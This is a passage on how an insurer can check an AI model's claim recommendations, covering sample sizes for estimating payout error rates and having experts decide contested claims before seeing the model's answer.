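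Samples also have to be fairly large. If 20 of 200 sampled payouts are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7% and 15%. If none is wrong, the rate could still be 1.5%, or 15 wrong payouts a day for an insurer that handles 1,000 claims a day. An insurer can use a sample of this size to check whether it has assigned reviewers to roughly the right work, but not to show that calculations are safe enough to leave unreviewed.

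**Expert decisions.** For a contested question, the 60% catch rate in the example has no clear meaning, and a reviewer who has seen the model's answer may just follow it. If the insurer wants human judgment on whether a leak was sudden, an experienced handler should decide the claim before seeing the model's answer and write down the reason. These reasons can then become guidance for later claims, so fewer need an expert.

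This takes more time than approving a recommendation, so the insurer can do it for only some claims. If 50 of its 1,000 daily claims are contested and deciding each one takes twice as long as a review, the experts need the time of 100 of the 200 daily reviews. Freeing that time is much easier if a script handles the calculations.
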